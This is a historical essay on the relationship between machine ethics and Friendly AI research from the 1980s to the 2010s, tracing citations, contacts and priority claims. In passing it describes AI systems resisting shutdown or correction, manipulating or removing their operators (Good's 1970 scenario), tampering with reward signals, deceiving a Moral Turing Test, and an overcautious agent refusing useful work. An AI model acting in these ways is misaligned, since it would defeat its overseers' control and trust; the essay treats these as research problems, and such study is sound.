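In 2011 Muehlhauser posted a draft answer on the history of Friendly AI to LessWrong for criticism, as part of a list of frequently asked questions he was preparing. The history ran from Samuel Butler in 1863 through Asimov, Turing and Good to Yudkowsky. He then turned to the philosophers and AI researchers who had asked whether machines could have moral value and how to get ethical behaviour from "less powerful machines". He gave several names for the field, including artificial morality and robo-ethics, cited ten works, and recommended the books by Wallach and Allen and by the Andersons as summaries. He added that Friendly AI researchers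 did not regularly cite this literature.

His example was *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011). It is a good example because its subject overlapped with machine ethics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky planned to cover the near future of AI, the safety of machines that approach human intelligence, and the moral status of machines, which Torrance, Sullins and Calverley had all discussed at Arlington.

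One reader wanted Muehlhauser to explain why the citations were missing. The reader suggested it was because Friendly AI researchers wanted ethics to be a dynamic part of the whole system, while machine ethics was mostly about attaching a separate module to a working AI that was not itself friendly. That description fits some machine ethics work. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed an "ethical governor" for military robots, a component that checks a proposed use of force against the laws of war and can forbid it. The description fits Wallach and Allen poorly, because they wanted machines to acquire part of their morality by learning, and Wallach had proposed making moral propensities part of a system's foundations. The comments also raised the question of whether machine ethicists cited Friendly AI, which the draft had not addressed.

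In the longer history of 2012, part of a series on strategy for AI risk, Muehlhauser kept most of the passage but changed the remark about citation. He wrote of a "significant communication gap" between the two literatures, citing a text by Allen and Wallach, and said that a paper he wrote with Louie Helm might be an exception. The new wording is kinder to his colleagues, because in the draft he had attributed the failure to cite to Friendly AI researchers, and here he blames no one in particular. By his account, the philosophers and AI researchers left existential risk to the futurists who had been discussing it online.

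Muehlhauser was harder on Yudkowsky, complaining that *Creating Friendly AI* cited hardly any of the relevant work and naming thirty-four items it could have cited. At least six of them belong to machine ethics or its prehistory: Versenyi's article, Good's "Ethical Machines", Waldrop's essay, a 1995 paper by Gips, Whitby's book and the "Prolegomena". In the year he made this complaint, Muehlhauser also left Waldrop out of his own bibliography, though the bibliography had a rule that explains the omission.

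In January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not neglected the major works on his topic because, as far as he could discern, there were none. The Arlington symposium had taken place two months earlier, but he was writing about AI as a global risk, and if that was the topic, most of the symposium's nineteen papers were not about it. Even so, his remark is too strong. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, had published a book in 1997 predicting that machines would overtake people within a couple of decades and threaten their existence. Yudkowsky may have known the book and thought little of it, but in that case he was judging the quality of earlier work rather than whether any existed.

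*History of AI Risk Thought*, a LessWrong wiki article by pedrochaves and other editors, brought Muehlhauser's account to more readers. It openly summarizes his series and covers nearly the same people in the same order. The editors give machine ethics two sentences, writing that AI researchers turned to philosophy at about this time and that fields such as artificial morality and computational ethics developed as a result. They recommend *Moral Machines*, misspelling Wallach's name, but never call the field machine ethics, a phrase they connect only with Good, for his 1982 plan. They also dropped Muehlhauser's remark about the communication gap, so readers learn that the two efforts were simultaneous but not that they were separate. Because the editors took the story from Muehlhauser, their article is not independent evidence for it.

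### How similar the problem was

Muehlhauser thought *Creating Friendly AI* had dealt with nine matters that mainstream machine ethicists had not. His list includes self-improving machines, existential risk and "hard takeoff", in which a machine goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time. Others are faults that a goal-seeking program might develop. In wireheading, a machine tampers with its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In what Yudkowsky called subgoal stomp, a subgoal displaces the goal it was supposed to serve.

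Most of this seems right for 2005. Judging by their titles, none of the Arlington papers is about a machine that rewrites its own goals, and only Bringsjord's reply to Joy is plainly about the largest-scale dangers of technology. But a list of what one group covered and the other didn't leaves out any topics they shared.

The two groups had much in common. The Andersons wanted a care robot to weigh moral considerations itself because its designers couldn't foresee every situation, and Yudkowsky distrusted lists of instructions for much the same reason. Both groups had to decide whose values a machine should act on. Wallach and Muehlhauser both read Asimov's stories as examples of simple rules going wrong.

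Machine ethicists and AI safety researchers differed mainly in how capable they imagined the machine to be. A moral philosopher could reasonably call this one problem at two levels of difficulty, but an engineer would probably call it two problems, because an engineer would first ask whether anyone can correct a failed machine. Histories can fairly call the two efforts similar if they leave room for both views. That description is misleading if it implies that the two groups could have swapped results, since a program that weighs duties in narrow medical cases doesn't show how to keep a goal fixed while a machine rewrites itself.

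### Allen's and Wallach's replies

For the communication gap, Muehlhauser cited "Allen and Wallach 2011", a chapter in the MIT Press collection *Robot Ethics*. The chapter is titled "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms, or Abdication of Human Responsibility?", according to the table of contents posted online by Stanford CIS (2011), an internet law centre. In it, Allen and Wallach summarised their 2009 book and replied to objections, including the objection that the book had not given Friendly AI its due.

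In a 2009 review of the book *Moral Machines* on a personal blog, Bayesian Investor described it as a mostly accurate survey of what commentators on machine morality agreed and disagreed about, but complained that it concentrated on software much less intelligent than people and was "complacent about the risks of superhuman AI".

Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI* quoted a reply in which Allen and Wallach placed their own project between computer scientists who still saw basic obstacles ahead and people who expected human-like or superhuman systems soon. Two separate groups, the machine ethics community and the "singularitarians", had formed around these expectations to make robots and software agents safe. The Singularity Institute was the prime example of the second group, and Allen and Wallach accurately described its concern as the existential danger from AI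 systems smarter than people.

Allen and Wallach also conceded that if Yudkowsky or anyone else worked out how to keep the goals of an advanced AI stable, the value for artificial moral agents would be apparent. They doubted that this would happen soon, and wondered what other advances would have to come first. Likewise, they wrote that nobody questioned whether machine learning would help machines acquire moral skills, but that discussing its use was speculation until better methods existed. Those methods arrived sooner than this passage might lead one to expect. Allen and Wallach finished by welcoming "further collaboration" between the two communities, which they thought more likely because of projects begun since their book came out.

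The reply is good evidence that the groups were separate and that both sides knew it. It is weaker evidence for a gap in communication, since further collaboration implies that there had already been some, and Allen and Wallach were answering critics they had evidently read. Muehlhauser's comment on the passage was "Meh", and he offered "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", his paper with Helm, as another link between the two groups.

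Allen was blunter when he wrote alone. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, an essay for *The New York Times*, he said he was sceptical about the Singularity and wrote that "friendly A.I." would need considerable scientific progress on a number of fronts. According to Moral Machines (2012), a blog named after the book, the essay appeared on Christmas Day 2011, which was within months of the chapter. Allen objected mainly to the idea that intelligence is fundamentally computation, which he thought several newer sciences, including dynamical systems theory and developmental psychobiology, had put in doubt.

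Allen also wrote that the optimists among the Singularitarians believed superhuman machines would be "essentially friendly to human beings". That belief is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's warning, though Allen may have had other people in mind. Even so, a newspaper reader would have taken "friendly A.I." for an optimistic forecast rather than the name of a research problem.

The essay also hints at why machine ethicists kept their distance. Allen reported that many of his colleagues regarded the idea of moral machines as a kind of joke. In the online discussion that followed, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected to machines that follow moral principles because, in his view, people don't make moral judgements that way. Allen replied that he had tried hard to avoid "a science fiction hope", and that AI enthusiasts were too optimistic about what general intelligence would take. Someone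 defending a small field against ridicule has little reason to associate it with superintelligence. This is an inference from a few comments, but it would explain why people who knew about Friendly AI wrote so little about it.

Wallach was more at ease with futurists. In December 2008 he spoke about *Moral Machines* at a Terasem Movement colloquium in Florida on "the law of futuristic persons". The published version, Wallach (2010), lists "friendly AI" among the names of the field the book mapped, along with machine morality, computational ethics and robo-ethics. Three years later he and Allen described Friendly AI researchers as a separate group. He may have changed his mind, or used the name loosely before an audience that liked it.

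He also read his audience the book's passage on the number of articles about building moral decision-making into robots. Wallach and Allen called that number a drop in the bucket compared with the writing on speculative futures, and they saw machine ethics as the neglected subject.

### Contacts before 2012

Bostrom's paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" describes a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and turns the earth into factories for them. Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence friendliness as its top goal. The paper came out in 2003 in a volume on ethical decision-making in humans and in AI. The volume's first editor is listed as "I. Smit", almost certainly Iva Smit, who had chaired the Baden-Baden workshop on the same subject the year before. If so, the group that soon adopted the name "machine ethics" had published one of the best-known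 early papers on Friendly AI two years before the Arlington symposium.

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, cited Bostrom's paper in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), which he submitted to the Arlington symposium but reviewers turned down.

Hibbard started from the social contract, the idea that ethics rests on an agreement among people who gain from cooperating. He thought this contract had moved towards equality partly because intelligence is spread roughly equally among people, and that superintelligent machines would end that equality. But the people who build such machines can choose the machines' motives. He proposed that the machines should learn by reinforcement (reward for good results), with the long-term life satisfaction of all people as the reward, and should attend most to whoever is least happy. He adapted this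 last principle from John Rawls, the American philosopher who held that a just society does the best it can for its worst-off members.

Hibbard took up a criticism from online discussions, that such a machine would manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. He called this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would be better than people at telling a happy person from a doll. The reply is not convincing, because a machine may know the difference and still pursue whatever its reward measures. Yudkowsky, whom Hibbard did not name, pressed this objection in a chapter he wrote the next year, where the machine fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

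Much of Hibbard's paper is about politics. He wanted a broad public movement, like those for consumer safety and arms control, to demand regulation of the values of intelligent machines, with international treaties to follow. Neither the logicians at Arlington nor the Singularity Institute was working on anything similar, and Hibbard belonged to neither group and disagreed with both. The organisers gave his paper a poster but no place in the proceedings, although it discussed superintelligence in the language of Hobbes and Rawls, which philosophers could easily follow. Because Hibbard did not represent Friendly AI, the rejection does not show that machine ethicists refused to hear from it.

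J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote about nanotechnology, is the clearest example of someone familiar with both literatures. His essay "Ethics for Machines" dates from 2000, and the Andersons included a chapter by him in their 2011 volume. The Foresight Institute, an American organisation for the discussion of nanotechnology and other future technologies, published an unsigned blog post, presumably by Hall, titled *Machine Ethics / Moral Machines postscript*. It links to a talk from a couple of years earlier, also called "Ethics for Machines", and notes that Wallach can be seen asking a question about 27 minutes in. Yudkowsky also had ties with Foresight. He and the Atkinses first discussed founding the Singularity Institute at a Foresight gathering in May 2000.

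Some academics read the institute's work to argue with it. In *Robot Ethics*, a paper subtitled "Why 'Friendly AI' Won't Work", Blake, Stahl and Fairweather asked how anyone could expect a being as alien as an intelligent machine to behave well. They judged the answer in *Creating Friendly AI* insufficient and proposed their own approach to building ethical artificial agents.

In 2009, Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton wrote a paper for the Singularity Institute on whether the methods of machine ethics would suit a superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm's paper, which criticised the field's candidate moral theories on similar grounds, appeared in the 2012 Springer collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Moor, one of the founders of machine ethics, was among the collection's four editors and so helped to publish the Singularity Institute's main criticism of the field.

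These contacts are more numerous than one might expect from the phrase "communication gap", but they involve few people. On the machine ethics side, almost all of them involve Wallach, Allen, Moor, Smit or Hall.

### Who cited whom

Citations show exchange between whole groups better than meetings between individuals do. Seven texts are too few to estimate a citation rate, and people had already commented on the citations in several of them, but the early texts differ clearly from the later ones.

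| Text | Side | Citations of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Friendly AI | None of the six machine ethics works that Muehlhauser thought it could have cited |
| Hibbard | Superintelligence, outside the Singularity Institute | None to the machine ethicists among 23 references |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Friendly AI | Muehlhauser's example of not citing machine ethics |
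| Allen and Wallach's chapter in *Robot Ethics* | Machine ethics | Discusses the Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky by name |
| Blake and colleagues | Computer ethics | Two of the institute's long texts, which are the paper's subject |
| Muehlhauser's history (2012) | Friendly AI | Thirteen machine ethics works in one paragraph |
| Yampolskiy and Fox | AI risk | At least eleven works on machine, computer and robot ethics in the opening lines |

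Hibbard's reference list is the most surprising. He was writing for a symposium on machine ethics, but his 23 references include nothing by Allen, Moor, the Andersons or Danielson, though they do include Hobbes, Rawls, Kurzweil, Moravec and a newspaper article on military robots. He didn't cite Yudkowsky either, although he was answering an objection that Yudkowsky shared. He was trying to bring the two subjects together but drew little on the literature of either.

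The last entry is a clear exception to the rule that people who worried about superintelligence ignored machine ethics. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) opened by noting a boom in work on the ethics of autonomous machines and citing many examples, from Allen, Wallach and Smit to Hall. They then recommended a different approach, so their citations show that they knew this work more than that they agreed with it. The same is true of the papers by Shulman and his colleagues and by Muehlhauser and Helm. Friendly AI researchers began to read machine ethics seriously around 2009, mostly to explain why they thought it was inadequate.

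Judging the machine ethicists by the same standard would be unfair, because the Singularity Institute gave them little to cite. The "Prolegomena" came out too early to mention *Creating Friendly AI*. Muehlhauser reported in March 2012 that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. He also wrote that Yudkowsky and a few collaborators had worked on technical problems of self-improving AI between 2005 and 2007 but published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up the development of general AI before safety had caught up. Machine ethicists had published proceedings, journal articles and books that were available in university libraries, so the silence on the Friendly AI side during the early 2000s is harder to excuse.

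### 2015 and after

In January 2015 AAAI, the association behind the Arlington symposium, held a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI contributed a paper called "Corrigibility" with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. They call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Most goals give a machine some reason to resist, since it can't achieve them once it is off. "Corrigibility" considers a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should stop when people press the button, and should not try to prevent them from pressing it or trick them into pressing it. Several obvious ways of writing these requirements into the machine's goals fail.

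Ten years after Hibbard's poster, an AAAI meeting on ethics accepted a paper on corrigibility from the Friendly AI side. This contact between the two fields was limited, because a corrigible machine doesn't need any view about right and wrong. The design is meant to protect people when the machine's values are mistaken. Susan Anderson preferred to start with programs that advise people, which provides similar protection more simply by leaving the action to a person, though it would be little help with a machine that could manipulate whoever it advised.

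Later that year the Future of Life Institute used money from Elon Musk to make a first round of grants for research on safe and beneficial AI. MIRI and Wallach each received one. *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach* (Kumar, 2016), a page on the institute's website, lists the recommended amount for Wallach's grant as $180,000. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, had a grant for a project on building ethics into AI. This was machine ethics, though not under that name, and he came to it from game theory rather than from the Arlington circle.

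Wallach's grant funded a project on "control and responsible innovation" in autonomous machines, not the building of moral machines. The project brought people from different fields together to discuss how to manage such systems. Wallach's draft final report, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, came from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Its contributors included the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had become one of the most prominent advocates of AI safety. One part is headed "Silo-busting, Collaboration, and Trust", which suggests that the people involved believed silos still existed.

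More than a decade after Arlington, the speaker at a 2016 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science also complained that the two groups mostly did not cooperate. The abstract, *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, puts machine ethics first in a list of subjects that AI safety would need, ahead of social robotics, resilience engineering and robot law, and adds that scholars in AI and these other fields commonly work in "intellectual silos".

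The Future of Life Institute, which had funded Wallach's project, later interviewed him for its AI Alignment Podcast. In the introduction to the episode, *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), the host presents him as someone who had been at work since the ideas now known as AI alignment were first taking shape, and no longer as a member of the other group.

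## Machine ethics as a forerunner

The podcast host who introduced Wallach in 2019 as someone at work since the beginnings of AI alignment was treating machine ethics as a forerunner of that field. Writers usually make this claim in passing. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Machine ethicists asked how to make machines act rightly.
2. That question is the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or humanity intend or value), or it is part of that problem.
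3. Machine ethicists asked it first.

If the three premises are true, machine ethics is a forerunner in the weak sense, because its members had the idea earlier. A forerunner in the strong sense also shaped the later field. The premises can't establish that. It would take evidence that the idea passed from one group to the other, such as citations, borrowed terms or people who moved between them.

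### The premises

The safest premise is the one about what machine ethicists asked. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview on the Austrian defence ministry's website, Allen (2010) explained that he and Wallach wrote *Moral Machines* to ask how to make the kinds of machines people were already building morally better, without first settling the nature of morality. He said that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train, and that most of the machines then making harmful decisions had no means of taking harm into account. Some of his colleagues had other interests, such as the legal standing of robots, so the premise is true of much of the field but not all of it.

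It is harder to show that this question was the alignment problem, because acting rightly can differ from doing what somebody intends. If a thief owns a machine that does whatever he wants, the machine is aligned with him and will help him steal, whereas a machine with sound moral principles would refuse. The difference is smaller if alignment means pursuing what humanity values, since moral principles are a large part of that.

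Machine ethicists and alignment researchers also need to know different things. Anderson and Anderson wrote in *AI Magazine* in 2007 that ethics looks easy because everyone makes ethical decisions daily, but that it takes study and experience, and that AI researchers should respect ethicists' expertise. This is good advice for someone who has to tell a machine what is right, but it matters less to someone who wants the machine to find out what people want or to let them correct it. A program that weighs written duties does what its programmers wrote, so the Andersons had little reason to ask whether it held the values they gave it. Alignment researchers often ask this, because nobody writes a trained system's goals into it line by line. Machine ethicists therefore worked on part of the problem, mainly which values a machine should have and how it should apply them.

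Machine ethicists predate Friendly AI by a clear margin only if the term includes writers who worked before machine ethics was a field.

### Asimov's readers

Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, began with the young Isaac Asimov, who was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators and imagined robots that engineers had fitted with safeguards. Waldrop urged people to think about the values they build into machines and suggested a way to build them in. The computer scientist Jaime Carbonell had written a program that used a hierarchy of goals to guide its reasoning, and Waldrop thought a similar hierarchy might embody ethical concepts. The hard part would be saying precisely what those concepts ought to be. He expected the effort to be instructive because people would have to explain themselves to a machine that had no information about them.

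This is close to the later worry about specifying a machine's goals, and it predates Yudkowsky's first long treatment of it by fourteen years. But Waldrop made only a suggestion, in a magazine essay, and was fairly hopeful about it. He did not argue that a machine with badly specified goals would resist correction, the possibility that made the problem urgent for Yudkowsky.

Gips (1991) presented *Towards the Ethical Robot* at a workshop in Florida in May 1991. He asked how free-ranging robots ought to behave and what their "top-level instructions" should be. He too started from Asimov's Three Laws.

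The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni went further than either by offering an algorithm. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way of making them safe. In one of its examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable files that it never backed up.

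They worked with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and gave it two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition $C$ that the agent must never make false. If $W_0$ is the state of the world at the start and $W_j$ its state after the plan's $j$-th action, then for every instance of $C$ and every $j$:

$$\text{if } C \text{ holds in } W_0, \text{ then } C \text{ holds in } W_j.$$

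The agent doesn't have to repair violations it found when it arrived. One advantage is that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

"Dont-disturb" constraints outrank orders, as Asimov's First Law outranks his Second. A "restore" constraint is weaker, because the condition has to hold again only when the plan is finished, and the user's goal overrides it. An agent that uncompresses a file to read it should compress it again afterwards, unless the user's order requires otherwise.

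Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against the constraints. Suppose that every file must either be on tape or still exist, and that the agent is considering whether to delete a paper with no backup. Weld and Etzioni gave the planner four possible responses:

- It can disavow the threat if the harmful effect was already true at the start. Here it was not, because the paper exists.
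- It can confront the threat if the harm happens only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. Deletion has no such condition.
- It can evade the threat by making the result harmless, in this case by copying the paper to tape.
- It can refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The check is quick, but the method assumes that the agent knows the whole initial state of the world, that nothing else changes it, and that every action has exactly predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these limits and did not claim to have found the right way to formalise harm. They left open how an agent should trade off small harms, such as how many eggs it may break to make an omelette. They were also wary of the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, because an agent that took it seriously might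 turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

The problem is recognisably the one that Amodei and colleagues discussed in 2016 as negative side effects, so Weld and Etzioni have a good claim to be forerunners in the weak sense. But they don't fit easily into the case for machine ethics as a forerunner, because they came from planning research and described good behaviour as "safe" and "tidy". The paper reappeared as Weld and Etzioni (2009) in the collection *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*, which suggests that those who kept it in circulation were also interested in the safety of software agents.

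Waldrop, Gips, and Weld and Etzioni all began with Asimov, and Muehlhauser and Wallach later drew on his stories. Because people who have read the same stories can arrive at the same problem independently, the resemblance between the early texts and Friendly AI is poor evidence that either influenced the other.

### Computing Kant and Bentham

The "Prolegomena" had a different origin. According to Allen, a leading figure in AI had listed topics where philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write an article. He was a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition, so he recruited Varner, an ethicist. They began with technical questions about whether a machine could compute an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's.

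By this account, the philosophers got the question from AI research, which makes it harder to argue that machine ethicists asked it first.

Allen later answered that there isn't enough time to compute all the consequences of an action, even with perfect information. A moral agent therefore needs dispositions to react acceptably, and principles for judging those reactions afterwards. Principles conflict, and he saw no higher principle that would settle every conflict. He and Wallach also distinguished operational morality, in which designers decide in advance what a machine may do, from functional morality, in which the machine can do some moral reasoning itself. This resembles Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents.

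The Moral Turing Test, which evaluates a machine by what it says about morality, is the part of the "Prolegomena" closest to current concerns. Its greatest weakness is that a machine that lies well would pass, and deception is what alignment researchers worry about most.

Allen chose to look no more than about a decade ahead in his research, although he said in the interview that he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren did not live among robots that could do anything a person can. A year later he wrote that the prospect of machines following moral principles, let alone understanding them, seemed remote. He was therefore working on an alignment question while deliberately leaving out the machines whose misalignment would be most dangerous. Accounts that call the "Prolegomena" a forerunner should mention that its first author set this limit himself.

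### Good's ethical machines

I. J. Good is the most important case because histories of AI safety honour him for the idea of the intelligence explosion. Writers usually quote his 1965 paper, as Connolly, Althaus and Skipper do in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. But Good had already described the explosion in 1959, when he wrote that it might result in a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

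In 1970 he called for an association to consider the subject, and explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. The machine could recommend older men with no fear of losing their jobs as its operators, then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and later imprisoned. People would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

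His 1982 paper "Ethical Machines" considered what that motivation should be. Good wrote that after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were nowhere near solved. He asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine, and did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them.

Most machine ethicists of the 2000s worked in the opposite order, starting with a moral theory and then trying to program it. Good's suggestion is closer to Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which also leaves much of the moral reasoning to the machine. But Good's suggestion has a serious weakness that follows from his own 1970 paper. A machine with the wrong motives has no reason to answer honestly about ethics, and people may be unable to switch it off if they dislike what it does. Yudkowsky's proposal at least gives the machine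 the goal of working out what people want from the start.

Good is better described as an ancestor of both machine ethics and Friendly AI than as evidence that machine ethics came first. If he was a machine ethicist, then machine ethics clearly came before Friendly AI, but the Friendly AI group also claimed him as an ancestor. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites three of his papers for the intelligence explosion in its opening sentence. Good treated the power of future machines and their ethics as one subject, which later writers divided.

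### What first appearances prove

Muehlhauser (2012) included a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* and listed "Ethical Machines" among the significant new arguments about AI as a potential catastrophe. The timeline has thirteen dated entries between 1863 and 1993, four of them for works of fiction. Waldrop and Gips wrote during this period but have no entry, presumably because neither wrote about catastrophe.

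Versenyi's "Can Robots Be Moral?" (1974) has no entry of its own either. Muehlhauser lists it as further reading in the entry for *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story by Jack Williamson about machines whose directive is to serve people and guard them from harm. The machines interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Versenyi's title concerns a different question, but Muehlhauser evidently thought the article was relevant to rules that misfire. The listing is weak evidence that Versenyi was a forerunner on that point.

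A list like this can prove that someone had published an idea by a certain date, but not that they were the first. That is enough to refute a claim that nobody had thought about the subject before the 2000s. One reader pointed out that Good had hinted at the intelligence explosion in 1951, eight years before the date of the entry that credits him with it.

A list of firsts also can't show that an idea reached anyone. It puts famous papers next to forgotten ones, and readers naturally assume that each writer built on the one before. Muehlhauser wrote that the ideas had passed "from mind to mind", but he also hoped that the timeline would show how often people reach such conclusions independently. The dates alone can't distinguish between the two.

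Another reader doubted that the timeline had been worth the effort. Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce hero worship, and that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he hadn't met elsewhere, though he had found none. This is evidence against influence in the strong sense, at least for the old texts he read, because an unusually well-read member of the Friendly AI group says they taught him nothing new. It isn't conclusive, since some of the ideas could have reached him earlier through other writers.

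### The first book on Friendly AI

Michael Anissimov, a futurist who wrote the blog *Accelerating Future*, called *Moral Machines* the "first published book exclusively focused on Friendly AI". Hall corrected him in *First machine ethics book*, a post on the Foresight Institute's blog. Hall's own *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* had come out in 2007. It grew out of his essay "Ethics for Machines", which he put on the web in 2000. The first poll on the institute's blog had asked whether he should expand the essay into a book.

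Anissimov and Hall both assumed that machine ethics and Friendly AI were one subject. Anissimov called *Moral Machines*, by the machine ethicists Wallach and Allen, a book on Friendly AI, and Hall answered a claim about Friendly AI under a heading about machine ethics. Wallach and Allen themselves wrote of two separate communities. *Moral Machines* is mostly about near-term machines, so it is not "exclusively" about Friendly AI, whichever book came first.

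Hall's claim to priority also depends on the definition. Danielson's *Artificial Morality* preceded *Beyond AI* by fifteen years if the subject is moral behaviour in machines. If it is a self-improving machine whose goals stay good, *Moral Machines* is not a contender, and Hall's main rival is Yudkowsky's long web text of 2001.

Hall was circulating his essay among Foresight's audience in 2000, the year Yudkowsky and the Atkinses first discussed the Singularity Institute at a Foresight gathering. An idea could easily have passed between Hall and Yudkowsky there, but nothing in the dispute shows that one did.

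### Top-down and bottom-up in a survey of AI risk

The best evidence of influence comes from the 2010s. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews proposals for preventing a disaster from artificial general intelligence. Sotala worked at MIRI, and both authors belonged to the community that worried about extinction. The paper divides the proposals into action by society, outside constraints on the machine, and safe internal design. It sorts the internal design proposals into top-down and bottom-up, as Wallach and Allen had done with ways of making machines moral.

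Sotala and Yampolskiy also include machine ethics in the argument. They write that machines already act too fast for people to step in, and that automated trading contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. As machines become more autonomous, people have to rely on them to choose well, and this prompted the creation of machine ethics. A general AI would be more autonomous still and would need "even more robust solutions". This is a cautious version of the forerunner argument's second premise, that the problem is of the same kind but the earlier field's answers may not be strong enough.

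Their ratings show how far the influence went. For the medium term they consider five proposals most promising:

- regulation
- merging people with machines
- confining the AI
- building an "oracle" that only answers questions
- giving the AI motivational weaknesses that make it easier to control

For the long term, they choose human-like architectures and value learning, in which the machine learns what people value. None of the seven is an explicitly stated moral theory. They cite Muehlhauser and Helm for the view that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable results in a superintelligent machine. For example, a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains to make them want things that are easy to provide.

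The long-term choices resemble what Wallach and Allen hoped for, since a hybrid system would learn much of its morality and Wallach thought that it might need emotions and a body. But researchers on general AI had their own literature on value learning, such as Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011). The machine ethicists' clearest contribution to the survey is a way of classifying proposals.

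Muehlhauser and Helm also borrowed the field's name. They said they wanted to develop "a machine ethics" suitable for an intelligence explosion, and recommended basing it on ideal preference theories, roughly, what people would want under better conditions for judging. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition than to anything in the Andersons' programs. Both borrowings came at least a decade after *Creating Friendly AI*, so they are evidence that the field influenced how the group later described its problem, but not how the group first arrived at it.

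## The charge of naive rule-writing

Muehlhauser and Helm borrowed the name "machine ethics" for a paper in which they argued that the machine ethicists' methods would end badly in a very powerful machine. Yudkowsky and others in the Friendly AI group had already made parts of this argument. It amounts to a charge that machine ethicists naively hoped to make machines good by writing rules for them, and didn't see how much harm a clever machine could do while following those rules.

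The critique has three premises and a conclusion:

- Machine ethicists govern a machine's behaviour by stated principles.
- Human values are too complex for anyone to state.
- A powerful optimiser, meaning a machine that is very good at reaching whatever goal it has, exploits whatever its makers left out.
- Machine ethics therefore fails when it matters most.

The premise about stated principles is a claim about particular people, and their papers and programs can confirm or refute it. The claims about values and optimisers could be true even if nobody had ever tried to program a moral rule. It matters a great deal whom the critics meant, and they often meant someone other than machine ethicists.

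### Yudkowsky from 2001 to 2011

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that "Asimov Laws", absolute bans such as a law that no AI may ever kill a human, have a strong instinctive appeal. People want the ban to be absolute because the machine might exploit any exception. Yudkowsky doubted that friendly behaviour was so simple, and asked whether a doctor is unfriendly if he gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who has knowingly asked for it. He also required that a Friendly AI not need instructions for every possible situation.

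He was much less worried about loopholes than later writers in his group. He called the fear of them the "Devil's Contract" problem and thought such scenarios "mostly anthropomorphic". In his example, somebody asks an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone. He argued that the story alarms people because they know at once that this would be unfriendly. They use complicated mental machinery to know this, and he argued that if programmers could build an AI that fully understood that complexity, they might not have to compromise on its design.

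This contains an early form of the premise that values are complex. But the Alignment Forum's short summary of *Creating Friendly AI* describes the work's subject as the design of goal systems rather than the content of the goals. Yudkowsky's firmest demand was that safety must not depend on the machine being stupid or misinformed, since it might not stay that way. The rules he doubted were Asimov's, not those of any machine ethicist.

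His chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk was published in 2008, but he wrote it in 2006, when he said he could find no major works on the subject. Its example of the smiling faces is an objection to proposals like Hibbard's, in which machines learn from rewards instead of following written rules. Muehlhauser and Helm also cited the chapter for the point that a machine trained on examples may learn the wrong principle, and that a superintelligence will create situations no example prepared it for.

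They cited Yudkowsky's 2011 paper on complex values for the idea that common sense is a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind may lack. This is a reason to expect a machine to miss things that people leave unsaid. It applies to anyone who gives a machine a goal, including machine ethicists, but it doesn't describe what those ethicists did.

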